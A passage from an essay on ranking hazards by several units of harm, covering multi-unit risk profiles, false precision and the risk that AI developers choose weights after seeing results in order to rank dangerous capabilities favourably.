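| Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | 0 | 0 to 10 | $100 million to $10 billion |

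Tornadoes rank above anthrax by deaths per year but far below it by deaths in the worst single event. Cyberattack ranks last on both measures, yet Lundberg and Willis rated its potential to disrupt government as moderate to high, the same as a pandemic's. They did the research in 2010 and 2011, so the cyberattack figures are old. They warn that comparing hazards by expected casualties alone would bias the results against cyberattacks. Like an earlier National Academies panel, they advise the Department of Homeland Security not to rank all its risks by a single number.

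If the units aren't combined into a total, one hazard clearly outranks another only if it is at least as bad in every unit. Lundberg and Willis give the example of hurricanes, which they rank above tornadoes on this basis. The example is doubtful, because their range for people displaced each year is higher for tornadoes (30,000 to 200,000) than for hurricanes (10,000 to 100,000). Clear cases will be rare with 17 units.

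RAND later prepared a similar method for the department. *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (Willis, Tighe and colleagues, 2018) describes the deaths, injuries and economic damage from 28 selected threats and hazards, both as a yearly average and for the worst single episode. With both figures, officials can see when two hazards rank in a different order on each. But the completed profiles are in a restricted volume, so the public can't apply its own weights to them.

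Someone still has to use a profile to set priorities. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) presents a way for groups to do this. Experts choose the risks and the units and describe each risk on a standard summary sheet. Members of the public or other groups then study the sheets and rank the risks. The paper's test case consists of 22 health and safety risks at an imaginary school.

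*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) reports a trial of the method with 218 risk managers. Rankings that people made by overall judgment were reasonably consistent with rankings calculated from the weight they gave each unit. People who disagreed about which units mattered most still produced similar rankings. Agreement was lower for a set of high-variance risks, though, and dangerous AI capabilities probably resemble those more than ordinary hazards at a school.

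A developer could publish a profile for each threshold, with a range for every unit. The profile would show outsiders far more than a label such as "High" does. It wouldn't show how the developer weighed the units, so the developer would also need to explain which units determined its decision.

### False precision and deep uncertainty

A total such as $12 billion can look more reliable than it is. The novel pathogen's total runs from $60 million to $60 billion over the range of probabilities considered earlier. Lundberg and Willis found that their ranges for yearly deaths overlapped in 26 of 45 pairs of hazards, so ranking the hazards by best estimates would often have given an order that the evidence didn't support.

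The usual remedies are to round heavily and publish the range. A developer with no numbers still makes the comparison, but less openly. In 1975, US nuclear regulators published the first full study of the probabilities of reactor accidents, and four years later they partly rejected its findings. But the study found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island developed in that way. SaferAI cites this history to defend its own rough estimates. It is a fair argument for publishing them, but not yet for relying on them, because SaferAI hasn't checked its models against real incidents.

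Rare attacks may have no stable probability to estimate. Lundberg and Willis point out that a terrorist attack, unlike an earthquake, results from an adversary's decision, and that adversaries adapt. Averages of expert estimates also depend heavily on a few extreme answers. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the human experts' average estimate of the risk with AI was above the range covering the middle half of their estimates.

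Here too a break-even value can help. If a death is valued at $10 million and people affected are given no value, the pathogen ranks above cyberattack as long as the model raises the yearly probability of the pathogen scenario by more than about one in 12,000. Experts who can't agree on a probability may still agree that it is well above or below that figure. If they can't, the developer shouldn't claim to know which capability is worse, and it has a good reason to guard against both.

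### Choosing weights after seeing the results

A company that knows its model is persuasive could value each person affected at $400 instead of $600 to keep manipulation ranked below the pathogen and the cyberattack. Neither number is obviously wrong, so outsiders would struggle to prove that the company chose the lower one for convenience. Koessler and colleagues see a similar danger with risk limits. Setting limits in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but gives it a stronger motive to produce a low estimate. They suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate each step of an attack, so that no one person can easily skew the total.

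Fixing the weights in advance has a drawback, because people often discover what they value by seeing what their weights imply. Someone who gives deaths and dollars equal weight may change their mind on learning that this implies a value of $5 million per life. That is a good reason to revise a weight, and a rule against all revision would stop them from correcting the mistake.

A developer could set its weights using invented or historical cases, revise them as often as it likes, and publish them before it tests a new model. Later changes would apply only to the next model, and the developer would publish the ranking under both the old and new weights. Regulators could also set the weights themselves, which would stop developers from choosing values that suit their own products.
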